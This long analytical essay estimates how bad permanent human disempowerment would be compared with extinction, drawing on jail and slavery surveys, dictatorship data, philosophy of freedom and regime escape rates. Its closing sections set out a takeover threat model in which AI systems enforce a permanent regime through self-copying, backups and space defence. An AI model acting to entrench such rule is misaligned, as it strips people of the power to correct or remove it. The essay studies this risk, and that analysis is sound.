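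Respondents' answers varied very widely, which the medians don't show. A blog post by Carter gives the spread, from the respondents most averse to jail to those least averse.

| Position in the sample | Time in jail as bad as an assault | As bad as a robbery | As bad as a burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 day | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 25th percentile | 5 days | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| Median | 1 month | 3 days | 1 day |
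| 75th percentile | 6 months | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 years | 1 month | 2 months |

A separate team, Bambauer and Roth, used the same method to study prison sentences. *Choosing Freedom*, an Inquest article by both teams, reports that women in that study were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. Stevenson and Mayson found no such difference, so the result may depend on the sample or wording.

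These answers rank harms but do not produce a quality weight. To get one, an analyst has to know how many QALYs the crime costs. If a crime that costs H QALYs is as bad as T years in jail, and the person would otherwise be in full health, the weight is:

**q = 1 − H / T**

The result is very sensitive to how much harm an assault is assumed to do. In the Home Office data, the injuries from an average violent offence cause a loss of about 0.0027 QALYs, roughly one day of healthy life. If a month in jail were only as bad as that, its weight would be 0.97. But an aggravated assault is worse than average, and its emotional effects can last for years. Suppose that it also carries a 2% chance of five years of depression, which the Home Office treats as a 39.6% loss of quality of life. The expected loss from the assault is then about 0.042 QALYs, and the weight for a month in jail falls to 0.49.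 The weight is about 0 if the chance of depression is 4%, and −1.4 if it is 10%.

Those probabilities are invented, but they show that modest disagreement about the effects of an assault can change the valuation of jail from almost harmless to much worse than death. Respondents also differ widely. With the 2% chance, the weight for jail ranges from −2.1 at the 25th percentile of respondents to 0.92 at the 75th.

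An analyst also cannot estimate the harm of a lifetime in jail by multiplying the harm of the first month. If every month were as bad as the first, 40 years in jail would be as bad as 480 serious assaults. The first days probably do a disproportionate amount of harm. *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024) reports that even a short detention immediately disrupts a person's ability to work. Someone who loses a job in the first days does not lose it again each month.

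The surveys work better for their original purpose of assessing pretrial detention, which does not require converting answers into QALYs. They show that people who imagine themselves as both the detainee and the crime victim dislike even brief confinement much more than detention policy implies. Based on one widely used risk assessment, courts would have to jail 40 high-risk people for a month to prevent one violent offence.

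### What a year in prison costs

Cost-benefit studies of prison need a value for a year of lost liberty. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman, 2020) grew out of a review for Open Philanthropy, a funder deciding whether to support reforms that would reduce the number of prisoners. Roodman valued a year of life at $100,000 and a year of freedom at $50,000, which gives a year in prison a weight of 0.5.

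Roodman presents the figure as one of many debatable choices in the analysis. It is a reasonable round number for testing a policy, but it is an assumption about the value of freedom, not a measurement.

The weight assumed for a year in prison can still decide the result. Including taxpayer savings, Roodman values keeping one person out of prison for a year at about $92,000. He thinks that prison in the United States probably doesn't reduce crime overall, but he also tests the opposite view. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, the highest estimate in that test for the value of crime prevented by a year of imprisonment is also about $92,000. At a weight of 0.5, keeping the person out of prison roughly breaks even. At 0.8, the value of lost liberty falls from $50,000 to $20,000, and keeping the person out costs more than it gains.

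Another approach is to count the years of life lost to prison. The blogger srconstantin, in *If Prison Were A Disease, How Bad Would It Be?*, cites a study that found a two-year fall in life expectancy for each additional year in prison, compared with release on parole. If the lost years would have had a quality weight of 0.9, a year in prison means a loss of 1.8 QALYs, before counting how unpleasant the year itself is.

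Parole boards may release healthier or more stable people first, which would exaggerate the effect. But if part of the effect is real, it belongs in the estimate of how long people live, not in the quality weight.

### Dictatorship and life satisfaction

Many millions of people have lived under dictatorships without being in prison, so their experience should be closer to disempowerment than prisoners' experience is. In principle, researchers could compare life satisfaction under dictatorship and democracy and convert the gap into a quality weight.

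In reunified Germany, the effect of freedom is hard to separate from the effects of economic change. East Germans gained free elections and the right to travel while keeping their language and much of their culture, but they also gained access to a richer economy, and many lost their jobs. A rise in satisfaction after reunification could therefore reflect higher incomes as well as freedom, while unemployment could hide some of the benefit of freedom. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, began interviewing East Germans in 1990, after the Berlin Wall had opened, so it has no answers from the same people under a secure dictatorship.

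North Korean refugees in South Korea have lived under a much harsher regime and can now speak more freely. But they took great risks to leave, and most come from provinces near the Chinese border. Their lives also changed in almost every way. They escaped hunger and fear, but often left relatives behind and had to adapt to an unfamiliar society. A refugee who reports low satisfaction in Seoul may be lonely, so the answer does not show that freedom was worth little.

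Studies that follow many countries over time can compare each country with its own past, which controls for lasting differences in culture but not for everything that changes along with the government. Dictatorships often begin or end during wars, coups and economic crises, which also affect life satisfaction.

A hypothetical example shows how to separate the effect of lost freedom from those of lower incomes and violence. Suppose average satisfaction is 5 out of 10 under a dictatorship and 6.5 in a comparable democracy. If people in full health report 8, and a life only as good as being dead scores 2, the quality weights are 0.5 for the dictatorship and 0.75 for the democracy. If lower incomes explain 0.9 points of the 1.5-point gap and violence explains 0.3, that leaves 0.3 points for lost freedom, or 0.05 on the quality scale.

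Fear of answering honestly could change that result more than any error in the other steps. If frightened respondents overstate their satisfaction by half a point, the real gap is 2 points, and the part left for freedom to explain rises from 0.3 points to 0.8. The loss from unfreedom is then 0.13 instead of 0.05.

Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask only how many are true for them. The other half receive the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "I am satisfied with my life". The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true, and no one has to say whether it is true for them. The method works only if respondents believe the survey is anonymous, which people in a police state have reason to doubt.

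An analyst valuing a future of comfortable AI rule should remove the effects of income and violence, because people in that future are neither poor nor in physical danger. But if the regime would itself cause poverty and use terror, removing those effects would hide most of the harm. The effect that remains after removing them is also an imperfect measure of freedom, since it includes whatever else the researchers failed to measure.

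### The implied weights

The table lists the weights from the prison and slavery studies. It has no entry for dictatorship, because a raw gap in life satisfaction would reflect income, violence and fear as well as freedom. All the calculations start from full health. For people whose weight would otherwise have been 0.9, subtracting the same losses lowers each result by 0.1.

| Evidence | What the weight includes | Calculation | Weight |
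|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Mayson, with average injuries from an assault | A month in jail, if the assault does no lasting emotional harm | 1 − 0.0027 × 12 | 0.97 |
| Walby and colleagues, labour exploitation | Fear, depression and PTSD | 1 − 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Walby and colleagues, sexual exploitation | Fear, depression and PTSD | 1 − 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Open Philanthropy | An assumed value of freedom | 1 − 50,000/100,000 | 0.50 |
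| Stevenson and Mayson, with an invented 2% chance of depression | A month in jail and its consequences | 1 − 0.042 × 12 | 0.49 |
| Reed and colleagues, all types of exploitation | Fear, anxiety and depression | 1 − 0.559 | 0.44 |
| Reed and colleagues, lost time only | Every hour, at the price of travel time | 1 − 48,500/70,000 | 0.31 |
| Reed and colleagues, labour exploitation | Emotional harm, dependency, malnutrition and back pain | 1 − 0.856 | 0.14 |
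| Reed and colleagues, emotional harm and lost time | Fear, anxiety, depression and every hour | 1 − 0.559 − 0.693 | −0.25 |
| Stevenson and Mayson, with an invented 10% chance of depression | A month in jail and its consequences | 1 − 0.20 × 12 | −1.4 |

Several results fall near 0.5, but one describes mental illness among slaves, another is a funder's assumption, and a third depends on an invented probability. They therefore don't show agreement about the value of liberty, and their average would have no clear meaning. For a harsh regime, the slavery weights that include only health are the most useful. An estimate can start from the measured rates of depression and add losses for hunger or violence if the description of the regime includes them.

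### Why permanent disempowerment could be different

Prisoners and slaves live in a world where other people are free. Police can rescue victims of slavery, relatives can visit prisoners, and some people escape. The outside world also reminds captives of what they are missing. A global regime would remove the chance of rescue, which should make life worse, but after a few generations people might also stop comparing their lives with freer ones. Existing studies cannot show which effect would be larger, because there have always been free people outside.

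Most captives also have some reason to expect their captivity to end. The Home Office's typical cases last between nine months and two years, and few people in the jail surveys considered more than a few years. Someone who knows their release date can plan for it, so the same conditions might feel much worse without a release date. But a short confinement concentrates the shock of arrest and the loss of work or housing into very little time. A constant weight taken from short confinements could therefore be too high or too low for a permanent regime.

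The weights also include other harms that come with confinement, and the direction of this bias is clearer. Jails are often violent, dirty and extremely hot or cold, and the slavery figures include malnutrition and repeated assault. Applying these weights to a regime that kept people safe, healthy and well fed would exaggerate the damage to their daily lives. But the weights omit the loss of self-government, so they could still understate the total loss. Correcting only the first error would push the estimate towards no loss, even though nobody had measured the size of the second.

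The people in these studies are not typical of humanity either. The Home Office counted about 1,500 suspected victims of exploitation in the UK in a year when it estimated the true number at between 10,000 and 13,000. Reed and colleagues assumed that the hidden victims suffered similar harm, but those who reach support workers may have been treated worse, or may have been better able to escape. Traffickers also often target people who are already vulnerable, so some victims might have been depressed even if they had never been enslaved. A regime that ruled everyone would also rule people who had never been poor, ill or afraid, and it could affect them quite differently.

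## Whether freedom counts apart from how life feels

Suppose AI systems rule a population of healthy people who choose their own work, partners and religion. Nobody can remove or overrule the AI systems. After several generations people rarely think about this, and they report a life satisfaction of 8 out of 10, the same as people in a similar society that governs itself. Both populations average 0.9 on the EQ-5D health questionnaire. If they are also the same size and live equally long, the loss ratio is 0.

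Many people would still think that these subjects had lost something important. Whether a quality weight should include that loss depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Derek Parfit in sorting the answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

### Pleasure, desires and lists of goods

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. They can still value freedom as a means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that on such views winning a Nobel Prize improves a life only through its effects, such as the pleasure it causes. In the example, people are equally happy with and without self-government, so a hedonist would conclude that those without it have lost nothing.

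Desire theorists think a life goes better when a person gets what they want, whether or not they know it. If people want a real say in their future, a regime that holds sham elections makes them worse off even if they believe the elections are genuine. But desire theorists have no obvious reason to count disempowerment as a loss for people who have stopped wanting power, and the subjects in the example may have stopped because they could never have it.

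Objective-list theorists believe that some things, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If a share in self-government is on the list, disempowered people have lost it however content they are. But they keep most of the other items, since they can still make friends, choose a career and learn the violin. Someone who lists autonomy has to decide whether it means only running one's own life or also helping to run civilisation. They also have to decide how much each item is worth, because the list doesn't include weights. Capability questionnaires such as ICECAP-A convert answers about a similar list into a score, but they do not cover who holds political power.

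### Preferences that shrink to fit

People with adaptive preferences have stopped wanting something because they cannot have it, usually without noticing the change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster compares them to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want little, so their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. In response, Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists capabilities that every society should guarantee, including political participation, even if people who grew up without them do not ask for them.

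The longer a regime lasts, the more it matters whether an analyst counts only the wishes people actually have. Suppose a regime lasts 1,000 years with a constant population, and people miss self-government enough to lower their quality weight from 0.9 to 0.7 for the first 40 years, after which nobody misses it. If the analyst counts only actual wishes, the average loss is 0.2 × 40/1,000, or 0.008, and the loss ratio is about 0.009. If the analyst assumes that later generations lose as much as the first, the ratio is 0.22, about 25 times higher.

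Adaptation alone is not a good reason to dismiss what people report. Hospital patients over 80 have also adapted to their condition, and researchers take their answers seriously. The rulers' subjects are different because the rulers benefit from their contentment and can encourage it through schools, news and entertainment. But upbringing shapes everyone's preferences, and people raised in a democracy may value voting partly out of habit. A fairer test is whether people would still be content if they knew both ways of life well and could choose between them. A regime that allows no alternative makes this test impossible, so its subjects' contentment is only weak evidence that they have lost nothing, and it can't be used to estimate how much they have lost.

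### Freedom under a kind master

Political philosophers in the republican tradition find the loss in the relationship between rulers and subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one of their standard examples, slaves whose master could whip them whenever he liked but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, these slaves are largely free, which many people find hard to accept. American colonists had a similar complaint about British taxes. A parliament that took one penny from them had the power to take their last, as an earlier entry in the encyclopedia describes it.

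Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican philosopher, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect other people's interests as those people see them. Democratic governments also interfere in people's lives, but citizens can challenge their decisions, so Pettit thinks law and freedom are compatible.

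Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to AI systems that are far more intelligent than people and treat them well. People could live as they wished only as long as the AI allowed it. "The pets of kind owners are still pets", he writes. Even if the AI asked people what they wanted and listened to the answers, people would still need the power to stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it.

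Sparrow also thinks an AI that will never want to harm anyone would still dominate people if it could harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI that was unable to act against human interests would leave people free, and he doubts anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be risky, since its idea of what is good for people might not match theirs.

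Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument also implies that it would be bad for God to exist. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and people could neither remove God from power nor meet God as an equal. Anyone who would still welcome such a God has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

The comparison with God is a good reply to the claim that domination is enough to make an outcome disastrous. It doesn't show that domination is harmless, because people might want God to exist despite the domination, for reasons such as justice or eternal life. God is also good by definition in Luck's example, whereas people would have to trust that an AI is good.

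Some of the harms Sparrow describes would matter to a hedonist too. People might live in fear that the AI would turn against them, try constantly to please it, and find it hard to make plans. In the test case none of these harms occur, so only the domination itself remains, and republican theory doesn't quantify how bad that is.

The theory also implies that many people are already partly unfree and so have less freedom to lose. For example, an employer who can fire workers on a whim dominates them. If complete freedom from domination adds 0.2 to a year's quality weight and the average person now has a quarter of that freedom, losing that quarter lowers the weight by 0.05.

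### What the experience machine can test

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the most famous argument that a good life involves more than good feelings in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A user would float in a tank while seeming to write a great novel or make a friend, without knowing that none of it was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in. If they refuse a happier life to stay in the real world, they seem to care about something besides how life feels.

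Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked students a version of the question, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused to plug in ignored part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to their families, which is a reason to think that plugging in would be wrong, but is little evidence about whether it would be good for them.

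People may also prefer whatever life they already have. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked participants to imagine that they were already in a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that many chose to stay, even when in real life they would have been multimillionaire artists in Monaco. FORRT's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one later study, which reproduced the main finding. De Brigard (2025) suggests in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that risk aversion may also explain why people refuse to plug in.

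| Choice | Researcher | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Plug into a machine or stay in reality | Weijers | 84% |
| Leave a machine for an unknown real life | De Brigard | 54% |
| Leave a machine for a maximum-security prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| Leave a machine for a rich artist's life in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Choose for a stranger who would be happier in the machine | Weijers | 45% |
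| Choose for a stranger who would be equally happy in both | Rowland | 90% |

De Brigard's version has a different bias, because staying in the machine is now the familiar option. Weijers therefore asked about a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. A small majority thought Boris should choose the machine. Weijers concludes that this less biased case provides no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

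Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that some of that majority may value reality but value a large gain in pleasure more. Rowland therefore made Boris's two possible lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked respondents to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that which life Boris had made no difference. People with no preference should also have ticked the two boxes about equally often.

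Rowland's reply deals with the missing option, but the result still doesn't show that reality is worth much, because someone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose the real life when two lives are equally happy. Experts also remain divided. In one team that studies what ordinary people think wellbeing is, Leiter accepts Nozick's argument, while Bronsteen and another co-author reject it.

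Refusing Nozick's machine also shows little about the value of self-government. The machine takes away contact with reality, and friendly aliens provide it in his later version. People under comfortable AI rule keep that contact, since they have real friends and know what is happening to them. The film *The Matrix*, where machines have enslaved humanity, is closer to disempowerment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against using the film to understand Nozick's example because viewers also object to the loss of political freedom.

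Weijers changed one detail of the Boris story that bears on autonomy. In an earlier version, people in the machine really made their own decisions, and 75 of 124 respondents (about 60%) thought Boris should connect. In the later version, people only felt as if they were deciding, and about 55% thought he should. We would expect a drop if autonomy matters, but this one could easily be due to chance, especially as different students answered a year apart.

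A more useful experiment would offer Boris two real lives, one in a free society that can remove its rulers and one under permanent rulers. Researchers could make life under the permanent rulers happier until respondents were evenly split between the two. If a life at 0.9 under those rulers seemed as good as one at 0.8 in the free society, freedom would be worth 0.1 quality-adjusted life years per year. Unlike Rowland's equal choice, this would measure how much people value freedom as well as whether they value it.

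### The value of different ways of life

Pluralism and self-government can each exist without the other. AI rulers might protect thousands of religions and cultures, while an elected government might ban a minority's religion.

Pluralism is valuable partly because people need different things. Suppose a regime allows only one way of life, which suits 60% of people and gives them a weight of 0.9. The other 40% have a weight of only 0.6, but would have reached 0.9 by living differently. The average falls to 0.78, and the loss ratio is about 0.13. No extra term is needed, because the weights of the people who don't fit already include the loss. An analyst who used the median person's weight would miss the loss, because the median is still 0.9.

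Pluralism might also be valuable in itself. The same regime could raise each new generation to suit the approved way of life, until everyone reaches 0.9. Nobody would be less happy than in a free society, but thousands of languages, religions and crafts would have disappeared. Some people would regret this as they regret the extinction of an animal they never expected to see. The formula V = N × Y × q leaves this out, because it gives ten billion nearly identical lives the same value as ten billion different ones.

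It is hard to tell whether people regret the loss of variety itself or the loss of its benefits. Having many cultures gives people more choice and more to enjoy, and lets societies learn from one another's mistakes. If variety had value apart from these benefits, there would be some reason to preserve a culture that all its members wanted to leave. An analyst who counts variety as valuable in itself should therefore also show the result without that value.

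### Three ways to include freedom in the calculation

The simplest way to count freedom apart from how life feels is to lower the quality weight for every year that people live without it. This suits losses that each person suffers separately, and it makes the total loss grow with the population and the length of the regime.

Another way to count lost freedom is to subtract a separate amount from the value of the whole future. This suits a loss that humanity suffers as a group, such as the end of collective self-government or of cultural variety. The amount is hard to choose. A fixed deduction of 50 billion QALYs is about a sixth of the 288 billion that people now alive would lose to extinction, but it is negligible if the free future would have lasted a million years. An analyst can avoid this problem by deducting a percentage of the baseline future's value instead.

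A third way is to cap the value of a permanently disempowered future, however high its welfare. For example, an analyst might set the cap at 70% of the baseline future's value, which keeps the loss ratio at 0.3 or above. This fits the view that comfort cannot fully make up for lost freedom. But it also means that once a future reaches the cap, curing everyone's diseases would add nothing to its value.

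Using the first two methods together can count the same loss twice. Suppose the baseline weight is 0.9, and a regime makes people slightly anxious, lowering the weight for how life feels to 0.85. In a time trade-off survey, free people read a full description of the regime, including the fact that nobody can remove the rulers, and give it a weight of 0.75. The further drop of 0.10 is the value they place on self-government apart from anxiety. The correct loss ratio is (0.9 − 0.75)/0.9, or about 0.17. An analyst who starts from 0.75 and deducts another 0.10 for lost self-government gets a weight of 0.65 and a loss ratio of 0.28. For the 320 billion life-years of people now alive, the mistake adds 32 billion QALYs to the loss.

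The analyst can either start from 0.85 and deduct 0.10, or start from 0.75 and deduct nothing. A separate deduction can usually be made from ratings of how contented subjects feel, but outsiders who know about the loss of freedom may already include it in their judgments. Researchers can check by asking some of the outsiders about the same society with rulers the people can remove. If the weight rises by 0.10, the original answers included that much for self-government. A separate term would then be appropriate only for something the respondents were not considering, such as the loss to generations born after they die.

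### Can freedom be exchanged for years of life?

Some people reject all three methods because they think rights and self-government cannot be traded against life-years. A right limits what others may do to a person even when violating it would have good results. For example, a government may not enslave a minority even if the majority would gain more QALYs than the minority lost. This is a serious objection to treating a low loss ratio as permission to disempower people, but a weaker objection to the ratio itself, which compares how bad two outcomes are and does not settle what anyone may do to bring them about.

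Others make the stronger claim that freedom and length of life can't be measured on a common scale. Someone might be unable to say which is better, 60 years in a free society or 80 comfortable years under permanent rulers. If the two lives were equally good, adding a year to the longer one would make it better. Yet many people would remain just as unsure, which suggests that the lives aren't equal and that neither is better.

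People might also be unsure because they don't know their own preferences well enough. In both cases, a range for the loss ratio makes sense. Suppose someone can only say that L is between 0.2 and 0.6, and is considering policies that each remove one percentage point of extinction risk. A policy that adds one point of disempowerment risk is worthwhile anywhere in the range, because it breaks even only at an L of 1. A policy that adds six points is not worthwhile anywhere in the range. One that adds three points breaks even at about 0.33, so whether it is worthwhile depends on where in the range L falls.

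Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, worry instead about whose values these numbers reflect. They argue that defining existential risk by the loss of future value ties the field to the beliefs of one group, which thinks that humanity should enhance itself through technology, that more happy people make the world better, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They believe that few people share this combination of views. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified even with consequentialism, the much broader view that only consequences determine what is right.

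Their best example is a future where people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction. The loss ratio can have a similar problem. Measured against a future with 1,000 settled star systems, a free humanity that chose to stay on Earth would have the same loss ratio, 0.999, as one that AI rulers kept there, although many people would see nothing wrong with that choice.

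Anyone who has to choose between risks of extinction and disempowerment accepts some exchange rate between them, even if it is unstated. Refusing to choose also implies an exchange rate, because existing policies leave some mixture of the two risks in place. Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody can identify a dystopia without deciding what is valuable. They suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and they want researchers to keep these value judgments separate from estimates of how likely a catastrophe is.

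This is a good reply to people who refuse to compare the two outcomes at all, but a government's choices need not reveal one consistent ratio. If it accepts three more points of disempowerment risk in exchange for one point less extinction risk, that choice implies an L below about 0.33. If it then refuses to accept four more points of disempowerment risk to remove two points of extinction risk, that choice implies an L above 0.5. The government may have made a mistake, or it may have refused the second policy because it would violate someone's rights, in which case the refusal is not evidence of how bad it thinks disempowerment is.

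The reply also leaves open who should choose the exchange rate. Cremer and Kemp note that Bostrom's proposal for extreme surveillance to prevent catastrophes may appeal to some people and appall others. If analysts publish the weight for how life feels, the deduction for freedom and the baseline future separately, others can see where they disagree and replace the values they reject. But analysts don't gain the authority to choose for everyone else by publishing these values, which is why Cremer and Kemp want collective deliberation to decide which risks are worth taking.

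## Permanence and the lost capacity to correct course

Most of the loss ratios so far compare a regime with a free future that lasts equally long. A regime that people eventually overthrow does less damage, so an estimate needs the probability that the regime ends. People who can't change their institutions also lose the improvements they would have made, even if the regime is pleasant. These two losses need separate numbers, because the harm from a short regime can outlast it, and daily life can stay the same under a permanent one.

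### How much of the future a regime takes up

The escape rate, λ, is the yearly probability that a locked-in regime ends and people regain control. If λ is constant, the chance that the regime still stands after t years is e^(−λt), and it lasts 1/λ years on average. Averaging that chance over a period of T years gives the share of the period that people can expect to spend under the regime:

**s = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)**

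| Yearly escape rate | Share of 40 years | Share of 10,000 years | Share of a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 25% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 63% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If life returns to the baseline after an escape, the loss ratio is the ratio for a permanent regime multiplied by s, the expected share of the period spent under the regime. A permanent regime that lowers the quality weight from 0.9 to 0.6 has a loss ratio of one third. Over 10,000 years, the ratio falls to 0.21 if the chance of escape is 1 in 10,000 each year, and to 0.003 if it is 1 in 100. People now alive have about 40 years left, so even with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, they would suffer most of the loss that a permanent regime would cause them.

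### What past dictatorships suggest

Dictatorships since the Second World War have been far from permanent. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded when 280 autocratic regimes began and ended between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders come from and who can influence policy, so one regime can outlast several rulers. The average regime lasted about 14 years, twice as long as the average leader. About 2% of monarchies collapsed each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes.

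An average of 14 years corresponds to a failure rate of about 7% a year. That is too high for λ, because one autocracy can replace another, as when clerics took power after Iranians overthrew the Shah in 1979. More than half of the breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy. If slightly under half led to democracy, the escape rate would be about 3.5% a year, and people would spend about 0.3% of the next 10,000 years under a regime that took power today or its autocratic successors.

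Dictatorships differ from the average in ways that matter for a future one. Preliminary evidence from Geddes and colleagues suggests that democracy is less likely to follow a dictatorship if one ruler had wide personal control over policy, or if the regime ended in violence. Rulers with such control also have more reason to cling to power, because 69% of them faced exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

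Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, cover more than 1,900 regimes of every kind from 1789 to 2016. They write that "all political regimes eventually die", but the rate has varied widely. Between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year from 1880 to the First World War, compared with about 20% in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. Thoroughly autocratic regimes survived better than those that mixed autocratic and democratic features, so an average over all dictatorships probably overstates the chance of escaping a very repressive one.

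These rates also depend on what counts as a new regime. Geddes and colleagues treat the Shahs' monarchy in Iran as a single regime from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again at the coup of 1953, which overthrew a popular prime minister. The coup therefore raises their breakdown rate even though it left Iranians with less power. To estimate an escape rate, an analyst has to count only the endings that gave people more control.

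### Why a world state could last longer

All of these regimes shared the world with other states, and the economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is a large part of why the harshest ones ended. His chapter "The totalitarian threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), examines regimes that tried to control all of life to remake human nature. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and Caplan sees no sign that Hitler would otherwise have lost power. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Both regimes were secure while millions starved, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good, so economic failure doesn't explain the timing.

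In Caplan's account, senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Totalitarian rulers could try to keep their successors loyal to the system by cutting the country off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals in technology and eventually in military strength.

The rulers of a world state would not face this choice. Their officials would have no freer society to compare with their own, and no rival could take advantage if the economy stagnated. Stagnation might even help the regime, because a rule against all change is easier to follow than a rule against only those changes that threaten it. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would have a similar advantage.

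Caplan expects better surveillance to make little difference, because fear already kept ordinary people obedient. The danger to totalitarian regimes came from hidden sceptics who rose within the party. Brain scans or genetic selection might keep such people out, and medicine that prevented ageing would mean rulers rarely needed successors. He thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power today if doctors could have kept them healthy.

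The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits. The collapses across the Soviet bloc were so interconnected that they amount to about one case. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, whose rule Djuve and colleagues date from 1615, is a rough comparison. The shoguns kept most foreigners out and lasted about 250 years, then fell within 15 years of the arrival of American warships. This fits Caplan's argument about isolation, but 250 years is far from permanent.

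In a post on the economics site Econlib (2008), Caplan puts the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. This figure combines the chance that such a government arises with the chance that it lasts, so the escape rate it implies depends on how likely the government is to arise. If the chance of its arising is 10%, half of such governments would have to last a thousand years, which implies an escape rate of about 1 in 1,400 a year. If the chance is 50%, only a tenth would have to last that long, which implies about 1 in 430 a year. People would then spend about 14% of the next 10,000 years under the regime in the first case and 4% in the second. Even Caplan's fairly pessimistic estimate is therefore compatible with a future that is mostly free.

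### How advanced AI could preserve institutions

A regime administered by AI might not face a succession problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* summarises an argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who consider an advanced AI system tasked with enforcing a constitution. Human officials die, and their replacements may want something else, but an AI system can make exact copies of itself, store backups in many places, and reload an original version to check whether its goals have changed. The constitution could come from a human dictator or from the AI systems themselves.

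Settling space could make a regime harder for outsiders to remove. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group holding a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The attacker would have to hit targets across light-years, while the defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Free people elsewhere might then be unable to liberate the regime's subjects, though they would still preserve an example of another way to live.

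Rulers don't need this technology when they first take over. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a dictator secures power for ten years and uses that time to find ways of staying for another twenty, during which advanced AI arrives and makes the regime permanent. The escape rate falls, so the formula for a constant rate gives the wrong answer. Suppose λ is 5% a year for 30 years and 0 after that. The regime has a 22% chance of surviving the first 30 years, and people can expect to spend about 22% of the next 10,000 years under it. If λ stayed at 5%, they could expect to spend only 0.2% of that time under it.

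### Reasons to doubt that a regime could be permanent

A coup, an uprising, a war or a reform by the rulers themselves can end a regime, and λ is roughly the sum of their yearly chances. Djuve and colleagues found that coups and changes guided by the rulers were the most common endings. A world state would have no foreign armies to fight, and AI soldiers might never mutiny. But if a 1% yearly chance of reform by the rulers remains, the regime will last only a century on average. For it to last 10,000 years on average, the combined chance of all these endings must be no more than 0.01% a year.

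80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a similar reason for thinking the danger less pressing than some others. A regime would have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. One rough calculation puts the risk at about 1 in 30,000. This is the product of a 10% chance that someone builds an AI system that gives its owner a decisive advantage, a 3% chance that the owner is or becomes a totalitarian state, and a 1% chance that the state can entrench itself for ever. Critics think the result is far too low, partly because nobody has justified the 1%.

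The loss ratio depends only on that last number, because the ratio describes what happens once the regime exists. Even a small chance of permanence can account for most of the loss. If a regime has a 1% chance of never ending and otherwise has an escape rate of 2% a year, the expected share of the next 10,000 years spent under it is 1.5%, and two thirds of that comes from the 1% chance. If the chance of permanence is 10%, the share is 10.5%. An analyst who averaged the escape rates in this second case would get 1.8% a year and a share of only 0.6%. The calculation therefore has to find the share for each possible escape rate λ and then average those shares, weighted by probability.

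Exact copying also doesn't guarantee that the regime will last. Even a fixed constitution needs interpretation as the world changes, and copies of the same system in different places could come to interpret it differently. Because the copies share the same flaws, an attack that defeats one might defeat them all. The founders also have to give the AI goals that it will keep and that they will not regret. These problems don't show that such a regime must fail, but a very low escape rate requires its designers to have anticipated problems that arise over thousands of years.

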